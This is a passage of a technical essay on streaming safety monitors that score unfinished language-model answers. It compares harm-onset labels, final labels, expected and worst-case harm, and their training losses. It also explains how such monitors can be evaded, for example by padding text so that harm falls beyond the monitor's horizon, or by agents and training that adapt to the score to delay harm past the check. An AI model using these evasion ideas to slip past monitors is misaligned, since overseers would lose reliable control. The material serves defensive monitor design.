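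$$y \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists t\ \forall z:\ y_{\le t}\,z \notin P$$

A rule is a safety property if every answer that violates it has a prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. "Never reveal a private address" is a safety property because no later sentence can remove an address already in the answer.

A liveness property, by contrast, is a rule that every prefix can still go on to satisfy. "Mention the emergency number somewhere" is an example, since the number could always come in the next sentence. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule combines a safety property and a liveness property.

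Fred Schneider later showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is observe a program's steps and stop the program. Such a monitor has no information about future steps, and the program could end at any moment. If a prefix would be unacceptable on its own, the monitor must therefore stop the program, even if later steps would have made the whole run acceptable.

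Schneider also notes that the decision to stop can depend on every step so far, so enforcing some safety properties requires memory that grows without limit. This seemed unimportant for real security policies, which needed little storage. It matters more for text, where the meaning of a sentence can depend on something many pages earlier.

Monitors that can hold back output can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a monitor that stores a program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had taken effect. It releases the stored actions once the whole sequence obeys the rule. If every run is finite, such a monitor can enforce any rule that a computer can check, provided that producing no output is acceptable. Model answers are finite, so a product that holds back the whole answer could in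 principle enforce any such rule.

A monitor can't hold back every action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then uses the reply. No reply comes while the monitor holds the email, and the monitor can't take the email back once it has been sent.

Ray proves a similar limit for checks that must approve or block an agent's action before it takes effect. Such a check can't enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. Checks on a streamed answer have the same limit once the text is on the reader's screen, although the product can hold the text back before then.

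### A perfect judge

Suppose that a judge never makes a mistake about whether a prefix would be harmful if the answer ended there. It rereads the whole prefix at every token, and the reader sees a token only after the judge has approved it. Let $H$ be the set of harmful prefixes. The onset of harm is then

$$\tau = \min\{t : y_{\le t} \in H\}$$

If the finished answer of $T$ tokens is harmful, $y_{\le T}$ is in $H$, so $\tau$ exists and is at most $T$. The judge stops the answer at $\tau$, so the reader sees only the tokens before $\tau$, which together are harmless. Adding $n$ harmless tokens before the harm, without changing its meaning, delays the stop by $n$ tokens, and the reader still sees no harm. If the product shows each token just before the check, the reader also sees the token at $\tau$, but none after it.

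So a perfect judge that rereads everything catches late harm without having to predict anything. The failures in the first table arise because real monitors stop reading, forget or dilute what they have read, split up the text, or check it too late.

The proof doesn't require harm to be irreparable, but that assumption is needed to avoid the opposite mistake of stopping a good answer. The judge stops every answer with a harmful prefix, so it leaves all acceptable answers alone only if none of them has one. Ligatti and colleagues call the two requirements soundness (the output always obeys the rule) and transparency (the monitor doesn't change a run that already obeys it). The perfect judge is always sound, but it is transparent only for safety properties.

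### When later text reverses the verdict

Some acceptable answers contain a prefix that is harmful on its own. For example, a useful answer to a question about medical myths might begin, "Drinking bleach cures infections," and explain in the next sentence that this claim circulates online but is false, and that drinking bleach can kill.

A perfect judge of prefixes stops this answer at the end of the first sentence, if not before. If the reader has already seen the sentence, stopping makes things worse, because the false claim stays on the screen and the correction never arrives. If the judge waits for a correction, some answers will end without one. As Schneider argues, a monitor that can only stop the answer cannot get both cases right, because the two answers are identical up to the point where the monitor has to decide.

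The monitor can solve this case by holding back the claim until the correction arrives and then releasing both. The length of the delay can't be known in advance, since the correction could come in the next sentence or at the end of a long list of myths. The model could also avoid the problem by writing "It is false that drinking bleach cures infections," which has no dangerous prefix. Whether a monitor can handle an answer correctly may therefore depend on the order of the answer's content.

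Later text can repair some harms but not others. A correction can undo a false belief, and a frame such as "the forged letter read as follows" can change what a quotation means. But a reader who has seen a private address or working instructions for a weapon still has them, regardless of what follows. Stopping at the first harmful prefix has no downside for harms like these, because later text could not have repaired them.

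Later text can also make a harmless passage harmful. A list of names may reveal nothing until the last line identifies the people on it as police informants. The perfect judge prevents this harm by blocking the last line, so the reader sees only the names.

Stopping the answer about bleach early corresponds to Berliner's positive horizon effect, in which a program takes an immediate gain and loses a larger one beyond its horizon. The monitor removes a dangerous sentence, but it also prevents the correction, which would have countered the danger and informed the reader.

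### How far the chess comparison holds

Even if a monitor scores the first 100 tokens perfectly, stopping there can make it fail for the same reason as the chess programs that Berliner described, because it treats an unfinished text as if it were the final one.

The comparison between a chess program and a plain monitor fails because only the program chooses what comes next. In the invented position with the trapped queen, suppose the program has 35 legal moves and only the rook check delays the loss. A player who moved at random would give the check about 3% of the time, but a four-ply program gives it every time because that line has the best score. A plain monitor only scores the text it receives, and the language model that writes the text doesn't get the score.

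The loss in chess is also more definite than the harm in a partial answer. When the program gives up its rook, the queen is already trapped, so −5 is the wrong score for the position. At token 219 of the poaching answer, the model hasn't written the instructions yet and could still write something else. A verdict of "safe" at that point is a mistake only if someone treats it as a verdict on the whole answer.

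Even when nothing adapts to a monitor's score, harm can fall beyond the monitor's horizon by chance or because of how people structure text. Instructions often follow an introduction, and a long report may not give details until late. The timing data that Kavumba and colleagues used contain few such cases, which suggests that late harm is uncommon unless something encourages it. But the answers in that data come from a test set, and real traffic may differ.

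Harm can be systematically put off until after the check if whatever produces the text responds to the score. A person might reword a request after each refusal, or a system might sample several answers and keep the one with the best early score. Training that rewards good early scores could have the same effect. Delay also requires less sacrifice in text than in chess. The chess program has to give up a rook to put off the loss by two plies, while adding another paragraph of harmless text takes only a few seconds.

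An AI agent that tries a different action after a block is also responding to the monitor. Ray shows that when blocking changes what an agent does next, recordings made without a monitor may not be enough to work out the trade-off between missed violations and needless blocks. A monitor that misses 5% of late harm in recorded answers could miss far more once the model reacts to it.

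## What should the safety score of an unfinished answer measure?

A perfect judge of prefixes measures whether the text so far would be harmful if the answer ended there. Developers have trained real monitors to estimate other things too, so two monitors can give the same prefix very different scores without either making a mistake. At token 219 of the poaching answer, just before the instructions start, a score of 0 is right for a monitor that measures harm in the text so far but wrong for one that predicts how the answer will end.

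### Four targets

Let $h(x, y)$ be the harm of a finished answer $y$ to a request $x$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, according to a judge who has read all of it. As before, $y_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ of the answer's $T$ tokens, $H$ is the set of harmful prefixes, and $z$ is a continuation. A score at token $t$ could aim at any of these:

$$\text{Harm already present:}\quad A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_{\le t} \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

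$$\text{Final label:}\quad F_t = h(x, y_{\le T})$$

$$\text{Expected harm:}\quad V_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[h(x, y_{\le t}\,z)\right]$$

$$\text{Worst harm:}\quad W_t = \max_{z \in Z} h(x, y_{\le t}\,z)$$

Expected harm is the average harm over the continuations that a model $q$ would write, weighted by their probability. Researchers call this average the value of the prefix. For worst harm, $Z$ is the set of continuations the developer counts as possible.

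The numbers in the next table are invented. The last two columns assume 16 sampled continuations, each of which the judge scores as 0 or 1.

| Prefix | Harm present | Final label | Expected harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching answer up to token 219 | 0 | 1 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 1 |
| Poaching answer up to token 260 | 1 | 1 | 16/16 = 1 | 1 |
| "To build a bomb, first you must", in an answer that then refuses | 0 | 0 | 15/16 = 0.94 | 1 |
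| "Drinking bleach cures infections," in an answer that then corrects it | 1 | 0 | 2/16 = 0.13 | 1 |

The words about the bomb come from Kavumba and colleagues, who use them to argue that the score should measure expected harm. They aren't dangerous yet, so a monitor that measures present harm may rate them safe, even though most continuations would be harmful. The bleach answer is the opposite case, since it is already harmful but the rest of the answer usually removes the harm.

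Present harm is the only one of the four that depends solely on the prefix. A monitor can only estimate the final label, because that label depends on tokens the model hasn't generated yet.

### Finding where harm begins

To train a monitor on present harm, developers need to know where each harmful answer turns harmful. Human annotators often disagree about the exact token, so the Qwen team computed it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the procedure for the streaming version of the monitor:

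1. Take an answer that already has the label "unsafe" or "controversial" as a whole.
2. Cut it after each token, and let several language models continue each prefix.
3. Classify every completed answer with the version of Qwen3Guard that reads full texts. Flag the prefix if at least 85% of its completions are unsafe or controversial.
4. Give each flagged prefix to a large language model, with instructions to judge only the text so far and not to predict what follows.
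5. Find the first flagged prefix that this model also calls unsafe, and mark its last token as the boundary. The boundary token and all later tokens get the label of the whole answer, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

The rollouts, as researchers call such sampled continuations, are not enough by themselves. Some models write harmful text after almost any prefix of a harmful answer, so a harmless token can have a high share of harmful continuations. The second check removes these cases. In the poaching answer, the results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

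| Prefix ends at token | Harmful continuations | Judge of the prefix alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | Safe | Safe |
| 222 | 90% | Safe | Safe |
| 228 | 95% | Unsafe | Unsafe (boundary) |
| 229 to 300 | Not needed | Not needed | Unsafe |

The instructions start at token 220, but their first few words are neutral, so the boundary comes a little later. A forecast would already be high at token 222, but the label excludes it because the judge is not allowed to look ahead.

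Training then compares the monitor's output with these labels at every token and averages the error over the answer. A second error term covers the category of harm and applies only to tokens not labelled "safe".

The procedure runs only on answers that are harmful as a whole. An answer that repeats the claim about bleach and then corrects it would never get a boundary, so its first sentence would presumably count as safe. Without the correction, the same sentence could be labeled unsafe. Labels for present harm therefore depend partly on how the answer ends.

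Kavumba and colleagues also object that boundary labels take a lot of resources to produce and are specific to one model family's tokens. The first objection applies to their own method too, since it also needs rollouts. The second seems easier to answer, because a developer could store the boundary as a position in the text and convert it to another model's tokens.

### Giving every prefix the final label

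In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first generation of Anthropic's jailbreak monitors without searching for a boundary. Jailbreaks are ways of wording requests that get a model to ignore its safety training. A language model used a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, to write requests and then both harmful and harmless answers to each.

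Every answer has one label, $c$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If $p_t$ is the monitor's score after $t$ tokens, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[c \log p_t + (1-c)\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

The sum is the cross-entropy between the scores and the label. It is close to zero when the scores are close to the correct label, and grows without limit as they approach the wrong one. Every prefix has the label of the whole answer, so the monitor gets a lower loss if it recognizes a harmful answer early. The other term is the usual next-token prediction loss, which Sharma and colleagues added as regularization to make the monitor less likely to overfit its training labels.

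The score itself can take two forms. Let $u_t$ be the monitor's raw output at token $t$, called a logit, and let $\sigma$ be the function that turns it into a probability, so that a logit of 0 means 0.5. The monitor can use $\sigma(u_t)$ directly, or it can use the highest probability it has given so far:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t}\ \sigma(u_s)$$

This cumulative maximum fits streaming better, because a product that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back. One high score anywhere counts against the monitor for the rest of a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues found that it improved results but could make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. They therefore started with the direct score and moved gradually to the maximum:

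$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(u_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t}\ \sigma(u_s)$$

Here $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### Averaging over possible continuations

StreamGuard, the monitor of Kavumba and colleagues, is trained on expected harm. To label a prefix, they let four models write four continuations each: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. A Qwen3Guard classifier scores the 16 completed answers, and the target is the mean:

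$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} h\left(x,\ y_{\le t}\,z^{(m)}\right)$$

At the last token the answer is complete, so the target is the answer's own label. The loss is again cross-entropy, with $\hat{v}_t$ in place of $c$, and is lowest when the score equals the target. Sampling happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard takes the prefix and returns one score, and by default a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe.

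Kavumba and colleagues saved work by sampling continuations only for unsafe requests and by labeling long answers densely at the start and more sparsely later. The exact spacing hardly mattered. A version with labels at the first token and then at every eighth token stopped 93.1% of harmful answers on time, compared with 92.6% for the standard version.

Expected harm and the final label are closer than their formulas suggest. Suppose that many training answers share a prefix and that a fraction $a$ of them turn out harmful. With final labels, the average cross-entropy at that prefix is

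$$-a \log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = a$. A classifier trained on final labels therefore also learns an expected harm, namely the share of harmful answers among those in its training data that begin this way. Kavumba and colleagues object that final labels wrongly mark neutral openings such as "The" as unsafe. That is true of the individual labels, but a classifier can't learn it, because plenty of harmless answers also begin with "The". The objection has more force for a long prefix that occurs only once in the data. Its label is then a single 0 or 1, where StreamGuard has an average of 16.

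The two methods also average over different sets of answers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the share of harmful answers depends on how many of each kind the developers generated. A prefix that leads to harm in half of the training answers might do so once in a thousand real conversations. StreamGuard's targets depend on the four models that wrote the continuations. The resulting monitor stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, but only 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. A prefix has a value only relative to some model of what comes next, and the model that a product runs may behave differently from all four.

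### What counts as the worst case?

If every possible continuation counts, worst harm is useless as a score, because almost any text can continue harmfully. $W_t$ would be 1 for both a joke about atoms and the start of a bomb recipe. Developers therefore have to limit which continuations count.

Evaluators could sample some continuations of the prefix and take the highest harm score, but the result then depends on how many they sample. If 5% of continuations are harmful, the chance that at least one of 16 is harmful is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. With 100 samples it is over 99%, though the prefix is no more dangerous than before.

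Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, consider only one continuation, the one a model writes if it always picks the most probable token. "Worst" then refers to the worst moment still to come on that line. If $g(y_{\le s})$ is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the text up to token $s$ is offensive, the target is

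$$\max_{t \le s \le T}\ g(y_{\le s})$$

They train a small network to predict this number from the model's internal activations. The calculation runs backward from the end of the text, much as minimax carries scores back from the horizon to the root. Roughly, the value at each token is the higher of the present score and the value at the next token. A second version of the network predicts only the score of the finished text.

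With Llama 2 7B, the version that looks for the worst moment flagged 98.5% of offensive texts, and the version trained on the final score flagged 96.0%. The first version also raised more false alarms, clearing 75.0% of harmless texts compared with 84.0% for the second. It gave earlier warnings in all five models that Karnik and Bansal tested. In gpt-oss-20b, its first flag came at token 12 on average, compared with token 29 for the second version. But Karnik and Bansal graded both versions by the score of the finished text, which is what the second version learns to predict. If a text is offensive halfway through but not by the end, a flag from the first version counts as a false alarm even though it is correct for that version's target.

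For AI agents, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses another kind of worst case. Its value function is the smallest safety margin the agent will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. A bad value means that even the best remaining actions can't avoid a failure. The value doesn't measure how likely the agent is to fail if nobody intervenes, so an agent heading for an accident can have a good value as long as it could still turn away.

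None of these scores covers every continuation. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models away from unsafe text, explains that a perfect guarantee is unattainable because developers would need to use finite data to train a classifier that correctly separates safe from unsafe text for all possible requests and answers.

### Mean, maximum or minimum

Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on different summaries of the sampled scores to test how much the choice of summary matters. If 4 of 16 continuations are harmful, the mean is 0.25, the maximum is 1, and the minimum and median are both 0. The first three columns of results come from 813 unsafe answers. The last comes from harmless answers in XSTest, a test set in which harmless text shares many words with unsafe requests.

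| Training target | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | False positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The maximum stops about 20 more of the 813 answers on time than the mean does, but it produces 50% more false positives. The minimum produces the fewest false positives, but the difference from the mean is within the variation between training runs, and the share of answers stopped on time is ten percentage points lower than with the mean.

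The late stops are expected with the minimum, because it is high only if every sampled continuation is harmful. This makes it a rough test for harm that no later text can repair, which is close to Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property violation. The Qwen team's 85% rule lies between the mean and the minimum.

Research on mathematical reasoning applies the same formulas to correctness instead of harm. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls the mean score over sampled continuations a soft estimate and the maximum a hard one. Since a score of 1 stands for a correct answer, the maximum shows whether a half-finished solution can still succeed. The safety equivalent is the minimum harm, which shows whether an answer can still end safely.

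Two features of the test make it hard to judge the maximum as a training target. First, the monitors' default threshold is 0.5 for every training target, but training on the maximum raises scores everywhere, so a monitor trained on the mean might do just as well with a lower threshold. Second, any flag before the end of the first harmful sentence counts as on time, even one at the first token. Since all 813 answers are unsafe, a monitor that simply gave high scores after suspicious requests would do very well on them, and only its false positives on other data would reveal this.

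### One opening, two answers

The targets conflict most clearly when a harmless opening leads to two different answers. Suppose the training data contain the poaching answer, labeled 1, and a second answer, labeled 0, that has the same first 219 tokens but ends with 81 tokens on conservation policy.

A monitor can't tell the two apart during the opening, so it has to give both the same score $p$. With ordinary cross-entropy on final labels, each token of the opening adds

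$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

to the loss. The derivative is $-1/p + 1/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$. Cunningham and colleagues give this argument in *Constitutional Classifiers++* as the reason for changing the loss. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would be on the verge of stopping both answers while they were still explaining why poaching is illegal.

The cumulative maximum lowers this score but doesn't remove the problem. In the harmless answer, the maximum can't fall again after the opening, so a high score there also adds to the loss at every later token. In the harmful answer, the score is free to rise as soon as the instructions start. If the opening has $n$ tokens and each answer has $r$ more, the best score for the opening is

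$$p = \frac{n}{2n + r}$$

This is 0.42 for 219 and 81 tokens, but only 0.06 for an opening of 20 tokens followed by 280 more. The correction is therefore weakest for long harmless openings, where harm comes late.

Cunningham and colleagues instead give the tokens different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t\left[c \log \sigma(\bar{u}_t) + (1-c)\log\left(1-\sigma(\bar{u}_t)\right)\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{u}_t/\theta}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{u}_s/\theta}}$$

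Here $\bar{u}_t$ is the logit averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the weights add up to 1. The weights are large for tokens that the monitor scores as harmful and almost zero for those it scores as harmless. The temperature $\theta$, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of this effect. At very high temperatures all tokens count equally.

The effect on the two answers is easy to calculate without the averaging over 16 tokens. Suppose the monitor gives the instructions a logit of 5 (a score of 0.993) and the text on conservation policy a logit of −5 (0.007). The table shows the combined loss of the two answers for three possible scores on the opening. For ordinary cross-entropy, the loss is the average per token.

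| Score on the shared opening | Ordinary cross-entropy | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 3.66 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.993 | 3.66 | 5.01 |

Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the monitor scores the opening at 0.5, but the weighted loss is lowest when it rates the opening as harmless, because the opening then has only about 0.01% of the weight in the harmful answer. Rating everything harmless would still produce a high loss. If the monitor also gave the instructions a logit of −5, all tokens of the harmful answer would have equal weight, and that answer alone would add 5.0 to the loss.

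The weighting does little to ensure that the monitor recognizes harm early. Once the monitor is confident about some part of a harmful answer, the rest of the answer hardly affects the loss. If it recognized only the last 20 of the 81 harmful tokens, the loss for that answer would rise from 0.007 to just 0.010. Even so, a monitor that recognizes instructions at token 290 would probably recognize similar ones at token 240.

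### Is 0.5 a mistake?

If the two answers are equally likely, the expected harm of the opening is 0.5, and a forecaster should give it that score. A score of 0 would wrongly make this opening look as safe as one that never leads to instructions.

The argument for 0 applies if the score decides whether to stop the answer. Acting on 0.5 would then stop a useful text on conservation as often as a harmful one, when neither contains anything wrong so far. A monitor that keeps reading can still act at token 220 or soon after, with better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues assume this kind of monitor. They chose a loss that heavily penalizes confident false alarms because one flag blocks everything that follows.

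One argument for forecasting is that "soon after" may be too late. If the product shows text before checking it, or if the monitor needs 20 tokens to recognize instructions, waiting exposes the reader to harm that an earlier warning could have prevented. But the forecast must also be accurate on real traffic. If only one such opening in a thousand leads to instructions, the correct forecast is 0.001, and the 0.5 reflects only the choice of training examples.

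Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much harm gets through if the monitor waits. Let $v$ be the expected harm, here the probability that the answer turns harmful, and let $m$ be the share of that harm which later checks fail to keep from the reader. Stopping a harmless answer costs $C_b$, and harm that reaches the reader costs $C_h$. If we ignore false alarms at later checks, stopping now is better than waiting when

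$$v\,m\,C_h > (1-v)\,C_b$$

A correct forecast of $v = 0.5$ can justify either stopping or waiting, depending on how much later checks catch. Suppose the harm is ten times as bad as a needless stop. If later checks catch nothing ($m = 1$), the expected loss is 5 from waiting and 0.5 from stopping, in units of $C_b$, so the product should stop. If they catch 90%, both losses are 0.5. If they catch 99%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05, and waiting is clearly better.

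### How the weighted loss performed

Cunningham and colleagues tested their loss on probes, which read a model's internal activations. They used about 7,000 conversations in which testers had tried to extract dangerous information, and set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The weighting and the averaging over 16 tokens each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and the gradual switch that Sharma and colleagues had used. The best probe, which read all layers of the model, let through about 1.4% of attacks.

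This supports using the weighted loss to detect harmful answers, but it doesn't show when the probes detect them. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged the answer at any point, so a flag near the end counted the same as one at the first harmful word. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the attacks' success.

The full system combines the probe with a larger classifier. The probe runs on all traffic, and the larger classifier runs only on conversations the probe scores highly enough. For those conversations, the final score is a weighted average of the two logits, 55% probe and 45% classifier. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours.

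According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the refusal rate is 87% lower than that of the original system, and the added computing cost is about 1%. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations, which amounts to 19 refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also report refusal rates in production for the systems they built along the way:

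| System | Refusals in production | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

On these figures, the final system refuses about a third less than the previous generation and somewhat more than the two systems in between. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. These results also reflect the probe, the second classifier and newer underlying models, so we can't tell from them how much the loss contributed.

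### Which score for which decision

When a monitor uses the score to decide whether to stop an answer permanently, the score should measure the harm already in the text, as long as the monitor can catch harm before much of it reaches the reader. A reviewer can then check whether that text justified the stop. If the product shows text before checking it, or if a few tokens can do serious damage, a score of expected harm is more useful, with a threshold that accounts for the consequences of mistakes.

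Expected harm is a suitable score for decisions that a later check can reverse. A product could hold back the next few sentences when the forecast harm rises, or send the conversation to a slower and better monitor. A wrong forecast then causes some delay or extra computation, but the reader still gets the answer. In Anthropic's system, the probe can reasonably escalate 5.5% of conversations because the system refuses only about one in a hundred of those. The probe doesn't forecast harm, but a forecaster could fill the same role.

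A forecast can also cancel an alarm. In FreoStream, the monitor of Wang and colleagues, when a token-level classifier flags an answer, a second model outlines the likely rest of the answer and reasons about the whole. The system blocks the answer only if both models classify it as unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the classifier that FreoStream builds on refused 28.4% on average, and FreoStream refused 7.2%. Without the second model, FreoStream refused 28.7%. With it, attacks succeeded slightly more often (12.5% instead of 12.0%). The second model also reasons at length about the text already written, so prediction may account for only part of the drop in refusals.

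Scoring an unfinished answer by the worst harm it could lead to makes sense when even a small chance of that harm is unacceptable, for example before an agent takes an irreversible action. For ordinary answers, it causes too many false alarms, as the results for the maximum suggest.

The final label suits decisions about complete answers, such as which ones a person should review. Work on mathematics has tested whether labels based on the outcome also teach a model to find where a solution went wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the result. Their rollout labels counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations reached the right answer. They compared these labels with step-by-step labels from a language model and with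 labels from people.

| Source of the labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Accuracy when choosing among eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on rollouts was the worst at finding errors, despite having more than three times as many examples as the one trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between judging a step and predicting success, since a model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, or go wrong after a correct step. The order was reversed for choosing among finished solutions, though the differences were small and taking the most common answer did slightly better, at 66.2%. Rollouts and the judge agreed about the location of the error in about 40% of the examples,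 and a model trained on only those found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The Qwen team's boundary labels for harmful text also rely on agreement between rollouts and a judge.

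## How much does predicting the continuation help?

A monitor can take likely continuations into account in two ways. It can sample rollouts when it makes a decision, score each finished text and average the scores. Or developers can sample rollouts beforehand and train a model to predict that average from the prefix alone, as Kavumba and colleagues did. The trained predictor needs far less computation per decision, but its mistakes are harder to notice.

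### The cost of looking ahead

Suppose a monitor samples 16 rollouts at token 219 of the 300-token poaching answer, each as long as the 81 tokens that remain. It generates 16 × 81 = 1,296 tokens, more than four times the length of the answer. If it does this every 20 tokens, it generates 33,600 tokens, or 112 times the length of the answer, and a judge has to read all of them. Running the rollouts in parallel saves time but not computation. At 50 tokens a second each, they still take 1.6 seconds from token 219 and four seconds from token 100.

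*φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which language models sample possible futures before committing to each step of a solution. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on six reasoning tests rose from 44.9% to 59.5%. Computation rose 48-fold, even though the method drops candidate steps to which the model assigns low probability and stops looking ahead once 70% of the sampled futures are similar. That much computation may be acceptable for a hard mathematics problem, but when every answer is monitored, it makes sense only for the few conversations that a monitor using less computation has already singled out.

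With a trained predictor, developers do most of the computation in advance. For *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, then trained a small network to predict, from the language model's internal activations at each token, whether the finished answer would be safe. In use, the network needs no rollouts. But it gets no new evidence about the current answer, so it depends on that answer resembling the ones in its training data.

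### How many rollouts are enough?

If a share $p$ of the continuations is harmful, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts miss all of them is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a monitor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is close to $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Harmful continuations | Chance that 16 rollouts contain none | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one |
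|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 44% | 59 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

One harmful rollout shows that harm is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. If $p$ is the true share of rollouts that are harmful, an estimate from $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 16 rollouts and a true share of 5%, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, more than the share itself. Reducing it to one point takes 475 rollouts.

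Sampling error also causes false alarms. Suppose a quarter of the continuations of a harmless opening are harmful, and the monitor stops the answer if at least 8 of its 16 rollouts are harmful. The monitor will then stop the answer by chance in 2.7% of checks. If it draws fresh rollouts at 14 checkpoints and the true share of harmful continuations stays at a quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 32%.

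Importance sampling can reduce the number of rollouts for rare harms. The evaluator samples from a second model, the proposal, which writes harmful text more often, and then corrects for the difference. If $z_i$ is a continuation from the proposal and $h(z_i)$ is its harm, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(z_i)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(z_i)}{p_{\text{proposal}}(z_i)}$$

Suppose 1% of the target model's continuations are harmful and 50% of the proposal's are. In the simplest case, each harmful continuation is 50 times as likely under the proposal, so it gets a weight of 0.02. With 16 samples, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for ordinary rollouts. In real texts the weights are unequal, and the estimate can be unreliable for kinds of harm that the proposal rarely produces.

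*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model answers a given query harmfully. The proposals come from altering a model's internal activations and save a substantial number of samples, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead applied importance sampling to inputs, searching for those that make a small model produce a rare output. This approach beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's logits. These techniques seem better suited to testing a model before release than to judging a live answer, because each estimate still takes many samples.

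### What an average hides

Two prefixes can have the same expected harm but call for different decisions. After one, every continuation contains a mild insult that the judge scores at 0.05. After the other, one continuation in 20 gives instructions for a weapon, which the judge scores at 1, and the rest are harmless. Both prefixes have an expected harm of 0.05, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 passes both.

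A scale that stops at 1 makes this worse, because it leaves no room for harms thousands of times as bad as others. But a wider scale makes the sampling problem worse. Suppose that one continuation in 1,000 does 1,000 units of harm and the others do none. The expected harm is 1 unit, but an average over 16 rollouts is 0 in 98.4% of cases and at least 62.5 in the other 1.6%, so no single estimate is close to the correct value.

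A trained predictor has an advantage here because it learns from many similar prefixes, so the errors in their labels partly cancel out. It still needs training data with enough severe cases and with labels that distinguish them from minor ones. The judge that Einbinder and colleagues used returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a slur counts as much as working instructions for a crime. Developers could instead predict each category of harm separately and set a lower threshold for the worst ones. *PGuard* has a threshold for each category, but applies it to text already written.

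### The value depends on who continues

A prefix's value depends on which model writes the rest. If one model follows the opening of the poaching answer with instructions a quarter of the time, the opening's expected harm is 0.25. If a more careful model does so once in a hundred times, the expected harm of the same 219 tokens is 0.01. A predictor trained on the first model's continuations would greatly overestimate the expected harm when the second model continues the answer.

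Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, makes the same point about reward models, which score the quality of an answer. A predictor learns what usually follows in its training data, and further training of the language model can change what follows. To test how well such predictors transfer to other data, Nikulkov had them pick the better of two answers from the first half of each. A predictor trained on the Skywork dataset was right 84.6% of the time on new examples from that dataset, 71.1% on a second dataset and 58.0% on a third. Accuracy on complete answers fell by about as much, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%.

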